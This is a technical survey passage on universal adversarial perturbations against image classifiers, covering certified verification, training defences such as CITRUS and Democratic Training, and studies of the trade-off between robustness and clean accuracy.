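A common way to prove robustness is interval bound propagation. It starts with the range of values each pixel can take within the budget and computes the range of every unit's output, layer by layer. If the correct class's lowest possible score exceeds every other class's highest possible score, no perturbation within the budget can change the label. These ranges are usually too wide because the calculation combines extremes that can't occur together, so a failed proof doesn't mean an attack exists.

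Checking each image separately also ignores the main restriction on a universal attacker, which is that the same v must be added to every image. Suppose two images lie on opposite sides of a flat boundary, each at distance 1 from it, and the budget is 1.5. A verifier that checks them one at a time can't certify either. But any single v can fool at most one of them, so a verifier that checks them together can prove that accuracy is at least 50%. Zeng and colleagues built a joint verifier of this kind, and two later ones, RaVeN and RACoon, give tighter bounds.

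Xu and Singh (2024) introduced CITRUS in *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, which they describe as the first certified training method for universal perturbations. For each batch, CITRUS computes an image-specific perturbation for every image. It then adds to each image the perturbations computed for the others, draws a small box around each result, and uses interval bounds to penalise possible errors anywhere in the box. The small boxes don't cover all perturbations within the budget, so the guarantee comes from running a verifier after training.

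CITRUS leaves out each image's own perturbation because a vector that fools only one image isn't a universal threat. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8, including that perturbation lowered clean accuracy from 63.1% to 50.2% and raised certified accuracy only from 39.9% to 40.1%.

Xu and Singh certify five images at a time and average the results. By the argument for shared training, this is also a valid lower bound on accuracy when one perturbation applies to the whole test set, but groups of five make it a pessimistic one. The table compares CITRUS with whichever earlier method had the highest certified accuracy:

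| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | CITRUS, clean | CITRUS, certified | Best earlier method, clean | Best earlier method, certified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, 25.5 | 99.3% | 98.4% | 99.2% | 98.7% |
| MNIST, 76.5 | 99.0% | 95.6% | 98.8% | 95.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 | 83.5% | 67.0% | 79.8% | 66.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 | 63.1% | 39.9% | 52.4% | 41.6% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 | 35.6% | 26.3% | 29.0% | 24.7% |

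The earlier methods all train for image-specific robustness. CITRUS improves on their clean accuracy more than on their certified accuracy, and at a budget of 8 on CIFAR-10 its certified accuracy is slightly lower than theirs.

In the same CIFAR-10 setting, the verifier could certify only 0.87% accuracy for universal adversarial training, although such networks had kept more than 91% accuracy under Shafahi and colleagues' attacks. The true accuracy could be anywhere between these figures. Much of the gap probably comes from the verifier, which certified 0.0% for image-specific adversarial training, even though those networks keep more than 40% accuracy under strong image-specific attacks. CITRUS trains networks that are easier to verify, but this doesn't necessarily make them harder to fool.

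### Defences from 2025 and 2026

All the training methods above were tested against new perturbations computed for the defended network, a test that any defence needs if its users expect attackers to adapt. Defences that add a component often haven't been tested this way. Mummadi and colleagues object that two earlier defences of this kind, a network that removes universal perturbations and another that detects them, assume the attacker doesn't know about the defence.

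In *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025) start by turning a layer's activations into probabilities that add up to 1 and computing their entropy, which is low when a few units dominate. They found that universal perturbations lowered the entropy of deep layers, and that the entropy for perturbed images moved towards that of the perturbation alone.

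Their defence changes each training image by gradient steps that lower this entropy, then trains the network to give the changed image its correct label. It computes no universal perturbations and needs at most 5% of the training data. Across seven networks, the success rate of attacks with a chosen target label fell from 79.4% to 2.8%, and accuracy on perturbed images rose from 12.6% to 69.3%. Sun and colleagues compared it with other defences, most of them averaged over six networks:

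| Defence | Targeted attack success | Accuracy on perturbed images | Change in clean accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Democratic Training | 2.8% | 69.3% | −2 points |
| TRADES, a form of adversarial training | 2.2% | 81.6% | −11.0 points |
| DensePure, which denoises images repeatedly | 1.0% | 80.2% | −12.1 points |
| Added layers that repair features | 1.1% | 46.8% | −2.2 points |
| Fine-tuning on ten known perturbations | 22.3% | 47.6% | 0.0 points |
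| Untargeted PGD training | 45.5% | 29.5% | −16.8 points |

A low targeted success rate can be misleading. The added layers stopped nearly all images from getting the attacker's label, but the network still misclassified more than half of them. The poor result for PGD training is also weak evidence about the method in general, because Sun and colleagues limited it to the same small dataset and number of attack steps as their own defence.

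The main experiments appear to use perturbations computed on the original networks, before the defence changed them. These perturbations, including those from four other attack methods, stop working on the repaired networks. The experiments don't measure how well the repaired networks would resist new perturbations computed against them, which was the test that exposed the weakness of the 2016 fine-tuning.

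Another recent defence, ZePAD, protects pre-trained image encoders that other developers build on. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) tests it with five attacks, including the original universal algorithm. Averaged over eleven encoders, accuracy under attack rose from 22.4% to 78.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 52.0% to 73.1% on STL-10, another ten-class image dataset. The tests assume a "semi-black-box" attacker, so they don't establish robustness to an attacker with full access who designs a new perturbation to defeat the defence.

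## Whether suppressing shared directions costs accuracy

CURE and universal adversarial training both make networks harder to fool, and both lower clean accuracy. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, Jetley, Lord and Torr argue that some loss is unavoidable for networks of the present kind. Their argument has four steps:

1. Moving an image along a strongly curved shared direction raises or lowers the score of one particular class, almost regardless of what the image shows.
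2. A network keeps much of its accuracy when its input contains only the image's components along the most curved directions.
3. Adversarial perturbations lie mostly along the same directions.
4. Suppressing these directions therefore removes information that the network uses, and leaves it open to attack along whatever directions it still uses.

The first three steps are experimental results and the fourth is an inference. The argument was made against DeepCloak, a defence that suppresses the activations that change most under attack, but it applies equally to the 2017 proposal to suppress the curved subspace, S_c.

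### Directions tied to a class

Jetley, Lord and Torr found curved directions much as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had for S_c, but did so separately for each class. They kept the most negatively curved directions as well as the most positively curved ones. For the class "frog", they started from images of other classes and used the nearest points on the boundary with "frog".

They then added multiples of one direction to many images and plotted the class score. In a Network-in-Network trained on CIFAR-10, one such direction is a diamond-shaped striping. Adding a mild dose of it to a deer changes the label to "frog", and the same happens to other images. The curves for different images had nearly the same shape and differed mainly in height, so the score behaves roughly like a sum:

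F_frog(x) ≈ G(a) + H(x⊥)

Here a is the component of x along the direction and x⊥ is the rest of the image. Moving x a distance s along the direction changes the score by G(a + s) − G(a), which does not depend on x⊥. If s is large compared with a, the change is almost the same for every image, and the direction acts as a universal perturbation aimed at one class. This could also explain dominant labels, since the directions the 2016 algorithm finds would already favour particular classes.

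A step either way along a negatively curved direction lowers the score of "frog" relative to other classes, so the classifier stops labeling frog images as frogs. The pattern counts as evidence against "frog", which is as useful to a classifier as evidence for it. The curved-boundary theorem requires only positive curvature, but classification depends on both positive and negative curvature. Even large steps along the flattest directions barely changed any score.

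Adding and subtracting a pattern have similar effects. Jetley, Lord and Torr suggest that this is partly due to the nature of photographs. A black bird and a white bird against a blue sky have opposite contrast but the same label, so a useful feature often has to respond the same way whatever the sign of the contrast.

### The directions that carry the accuracy

For the second step, the researchers kept d directions per class, combined them into one subspace, and projected every image onto that subspace before classifying it. A few strongly curved directions were often enough to recover much of the accuracy. Positively and negatively curved directions recovered about the same amount, and the flattest directions recovered less.

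Training and test accuracy were nearly equal on the most curved directions and diverged only as less important directions were added. The vulnerable directions therefore capture patterns that hold for new images and are not a product of overfitting in the usual sense.

For the third step, they projected perturbations from DeepFool, FGSM and the original universal algorithm onto the same subspaces. The subspaces that gave high accuracy also contained most of the perturbations' length. They also ran DeepFool with its gradients confined to one subspace at a time, with each subspace built from singular vectors of earlier DeepFool perturbations. It found short perturbations only in subspaces where the projected images still showed recognisable objects.

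Part of this link holds for any classifier, because a direction that doesn't affect the scores can't affect accuracy or help an attack. In a two-class linear classifier, only the direction of the weight vector w affects either. The more informative finding is that relatively few directions work for so many different images.

### Shrinking AlexNet's inputs

The researchers tested the fourth step on AlexNet, an ImageNet network that takes images of 227 × 227 pixels. They shrank each image and enlarged it again before classification, which discards fine detail. They computed DeepFool perturbations for the original network, multiplied them by a factor f, and passed the perturbed images through the same resizing. The results for 2,000 test images were:

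| Pixels a side | Clean accuracy | Fooling rate, f = 1 | f = 2 | f = 5 | f = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 227 | 57.75% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 | 55.80% | 32.75% | 77.25% | 94.35% | 97.65% |
| 150 | 53.50% | 35.55% | 58.35% | 89.25% | 95.65% |
| 100 | 48.10% | 41.65% | 49.25% | 74.80% | 88.30% |

At 100 pixels a side, accuracy fell by almost ten points while robustness appeared to improve, with the fooling rate falling to 41.65%. Making the perturbations ten times longer brought the fooling rate back to 88.30%, though their average length after resizing was still only about 380, or 1.5% of the average image's.

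The initial drop is weak evidence about robustness. DeepFool stops just beyond the boundary, so a perturbation that loses some of its length usually fails. Shrinking the images to 200 pixels removed only a sixth of the average length, yet two-thirds of the perturbations stopped working. At f = 1, the fooling rate then rises as the images get smaller, even though more of each perturbation is lost, probably because shrinking changes some labels by itself. If so, the attack didn't cause all of the 88.30% either.

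An attacker who knows about the resizing can do better than lengthen old perturbations. When Jetley, Lord and Torr restricted DeepFool to the directions that survive the shrinking, it was as effective as before and needed shorter perturbations. For this network, compression reduced accuracy and gave little protection. However, the test used only image-specific perturbations, so it doesn't show how well universal ones survive.

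### What retraining could change

These experiments remove directions from networks that have already been trained, so they measure how much a particular network depends on a direction, not how much information remains in the other directions.

Suppose either of two features is enough to classify every input correctly. Feature A is +0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other, while feature B is +1 and −1. A network that relies on A falls to 50% accuracy if we delete A. After retraining on B, it returns to 100%, and a perturbation has to be ten times as large to change its prediction. This is consistent with Jetley, Lord and Torr's conclusion that an effective defence must make networks use features in a fundamentally more insightful way than they do now.

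There are less drastic ways to suppress a direction than deleting it. If natural images have components between −50 and 50 along some direction, a network could respond normally within that range and level off outside it. Clean images would be unaffected, and a perturbation of 2,000 would do no more damage than one of 100. Either could still move an image from one end of the range to the other, so this removes only part of the vulnerability.

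The four-step argument implies that suppressing shared directions loses some accuracy, but it doesn't determine how much. The loss can be small. Universal adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of Shafahi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network by less than two percentage points.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, come closer to the missing retraining test. They repeated an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues that uses an adversarially trained network to build new CIFAR-10 training images. Starting from one photograph, they changed the pixels until the network's last hidden layer responded much as it does to a second photograph. They gave the result the second photograph's label. The new images should then contain mainly the features that a robust network uses. Next, they trained a fresh network on these images in the ordinary way:

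| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ budget 3 | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ budget 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary, on the new images | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% |
| Adversarial | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% |

The fresh network lost ten points of clean accuracy and had almost no robustness at the larger budget. Crawford and colleagues used it to build another set of images, which resembled the ones they had built from an ordinary network. They conclude that fragile features had re-emerged. This supports the second half of step 4 even after retraining. But adversarial training gave higher clean accuracy and far more robustness, so a network could learn better features when trained to be robust.

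Some vulnerabilities have little to do with useful features. Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of an ordinary network from different random starting weights and checked whether successful attacks on the first also changed the copies' outputs. At a budget of 1, 64% of the successful attacks changed the copies' outputs by less than a tenth of the typical difference between clean images of the two classes. At a budget of 8, only 0.2% had so little effect. They call the attacks that don't transfer "adversarial bugs" and link them to sharp bends in the loss.

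Removing such bugs needn't lower accuracy, but it gives little protection against larger perturbations. Training with SAM, which seeks flat minima, raised accuracy under attack from 66.5% to 79.1% at a perturbation budget of 1 but made no real difference at 8. Universal perturbations usually have budgets of 8 or more and transfer between networks, so most of them probably exploit shared features rather than bugs.

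### How much useful signal universal perturbations contain

Park and colleagues found that universal perturbations contain some information about the classes, but much less than image-specific perturbations do. One might expect them to contain a lot if they lie along the directions that networks use to classify. The team worked mainly with a ResNet-18 and ten broad ImageNet classes, such as birds, dogs and trucks. They targeted a chosen class with perturbations that had an ℓ2 norm of 6 for pixel values from 0 to 1, or 1,530 on the 0-to-255 scale.

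Their main experiment also follows a method of Ilyas and colleagues. For each training image, they chose a class at random, added a perturbation that made the network predict that class, and changed the image's label to match. For example, a photograph of a dog with a "bird" perturbation was labelled "bird". The photographs no longer predicted the labels, so a new network could learn only from the perturbations. If it then classified unaltered photographs better than chance, the perturbations had to contain patterns that also occur in real images of those classes.

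| Dataset and norm budget | Image-specific perturbations | Universal perturbations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten ImageNet classes, ℓ2 | 74.5% | 23.2% |
| Ten ImageNet classes, ℓ∞ | 78.7% | 26.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 64.3% | 23.3% |

The useful signal shrinks quickly as one perturbation has to work on more images. Test accuracy fell from 57.1% for perturbations shared by two images to 34.3% for 16 and 19.1% for 256, where chance is 10%. Image-specific perturbations of half the norm gave 76.6%, so dividing the norm budget between images doesn't explain the drop.

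Small perturbations can also slightly strengthen robust features, such as an object's overall shape, and this might explain what little the new network learned. To check, Park and colleagues shifted the labels so that robust features pointed to the wrong class. Accuracy with universal ℓ∞ perturbations was still 19.1%, so the network learned something from fragile features.

The weak result may also be due to a lack of variety in the perturbations. Universal perturbations for the same class look much alike, so a network can fit the training set by detecting a fixed pattern that no photograph contains. Using more distinct perturbations improved accuracy only marginally, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because image-specific perturbations vary far more.

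Universal perturbations also differ from image-specific ones in where their effect lies. Park and colleagues cut random 80 × 80 patches out of universal perturbations and tested each patch by itself. In the most effective patches, a person could recognise the target, such as a bird's head. Image-specific perturbations have no such recognisable regions.

Shifting a universal perturbation sideways weakened it but left it partly effective, while image-specific perturbations did no better than chance after a shift of more than eight pixels. Park and colleagues explain that a shifted photograph is still a plausible photograph, so a universal perturbation must work on it too. If the network treats shifted inputs alike, shifting the photograph has the same effect as shifting the perturbation the other way.

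Shifted copies of a pattern can be nearly perpendicular, so a single visual feature may occupy many dimensions of S_c, one for each of many positions. Park and colleagues similarly doubt that universal perturbations are really diverse just because their inner products are small.

### How far the two results conflict

Jetley, Lord and Torr tested which components of a photograph a trained network uses, with subspaces that had many directions per class, while Park and colleagues tested what a new network learns from fixed perturbations. A universal perturbation can lie entirely within the directions used for classification and still represent only a small part of them. For example, if ten classes had 20 useful directions each, ten fixed patterns would span at most ten of the 200 dimensions.

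Researchers disagree about what these directions look like. Jetley, Lord and Torr describe theirs as low-level patterns with no clear link to the class, while Park and colleagues see birds' heads and outlines of cars. Jetley, Lord and Torr's curvature patterns are eigenvectors from networks for small images, whereas Park and colleagues optimised their patterns to produce a label, mostly on larger images. Either the method or the image size could explain the disagreement.

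Park and colleagues' result suggests that resisting only universal perturbations should reduce accuracy less than resisting image-specific ones, because the network gives up less useful signal. Universal training did reduce the clean accuracy of Shafahi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network much less than image-specific training. But this is weak evidence for the explanation, because universal perturbations are also easier to resist than image-specific ones of the same maximum size.

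### The trade-off in recent work

Most recent research on the trade-off between robustness and accuracy concerns image-specific robustness. A classifier that is robust to image-specific perturbations up to a given size is also robust to universal perturbations up to that size, so universal robustness need not reduce accuracy more than image-specific robustness does.

*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) summarises two common explanations for the loss of accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues showed that accuracy and robustness inherently conflict for some data distributions, and Ilyas and colleagues attribute the loss to features that predict the class but change under small perturbations.

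A simple example shows that robustness and accuracy can conflict unavoidably. Suppose one robust feature indicates the right class 90% of the time. Another 10,000 weak features each average +0.02 for one class and −0.02 for the other, with independent normal noise of standard deviation 1. The mean of the weak features indicates the right class 97.7% of the time. But shifting each weak feature by 0.02 toward the other class's average erases the difference between the classes, and shifting each by 0.04 reverses it. A classifier that must withstand such changes can rely only on the robust feature, so its accuracy falls to 90%, however much training data it has.

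*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that adversarial pretraining can lower the clean accuracy of a simplified type of transformer, even with unlimited data. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) finds that adversarially trained models systematically drop fragile features, and suggests that each feature an attacker can flip raises the training loss.

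Image classifiers may not have to trade accuracy for robustness. If images of different classes always lie more than 2ξ apart, a classifier that gives each point the label of the nearest image can be both accurate and robust to perturbations of size up to ξ. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found this separation in common datasets. The separation shows only that such a classifier exists, and a network still has to learn one from a limited training set.

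In practice, robust networks are still substantially less accurate on clean images. In Bunzel's comparison, their accuracy was on average 8.5 points lower than that of standard networks of the same design on ImageNet, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4, and 14.0 points lower on CIFAR-100, with a budget of 8. Both gaps were larger than the one on CIFAR-10. Some of the robust networks used extra training data, so adversarial training alone may reduce accuracy more. The average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet networks has risen from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024.

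These averages combine losses and gains. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with a robust one on 50,000 clean ImageNet images. Only the ordinary network was right on 10.0% of the images, and only the robust network was right on 4.3%, so the robust network's accuracy was 5.7 points lower. The researchers attribute the gains to fragile patterns that mislead the ordinary network. Removing fine detail corrected the ordinary network's answer on 31.8% of the images that only the robust network had classified correctly.

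Part of this could be ordinary variation. Two normally trained networks also disagree on some images, and an image near a boundary can change label after almost any alteration. When Zhang and colleagues cropped 2% from the images' edges, 738 of the 2,140 images in this group left it and 873 others joined. The misleading patterns also don't act like universal perturbations, since they produced the same wrong label in only 0.17% of cases when transplanted onto other photographs.

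Better training recovers a little accuracy. Wang and colleagues studied images whose predicted labels an attack could change with a tenth of the usual perturbation budget. Varying how strongly training perturbed these images hardly affected robustness but did affect clean accuracy. Their method perturbs them less and adds a penalty whose leading terms, by their formula, are second derivatives, so it discourages curvature, as CURE does. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it raised clean accuracy from 82.9% with standard adversarial training to 83.7%, and accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.7% to 47.9%.

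Giving more weight to clean images doesn't always reduce robustness either. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports results for networks trained across a range of budgets. Doubling the weight on clean CIFAR-10 images raised ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 92.1% to 92.8% and its robust accuracy at a budget of 8 from 43.5% to 44.9%. For a WideResNet, the same change raised clean accuracy from 94.2% to 94.6% but lowered robust accuracy from 48.3% to 46.6%.
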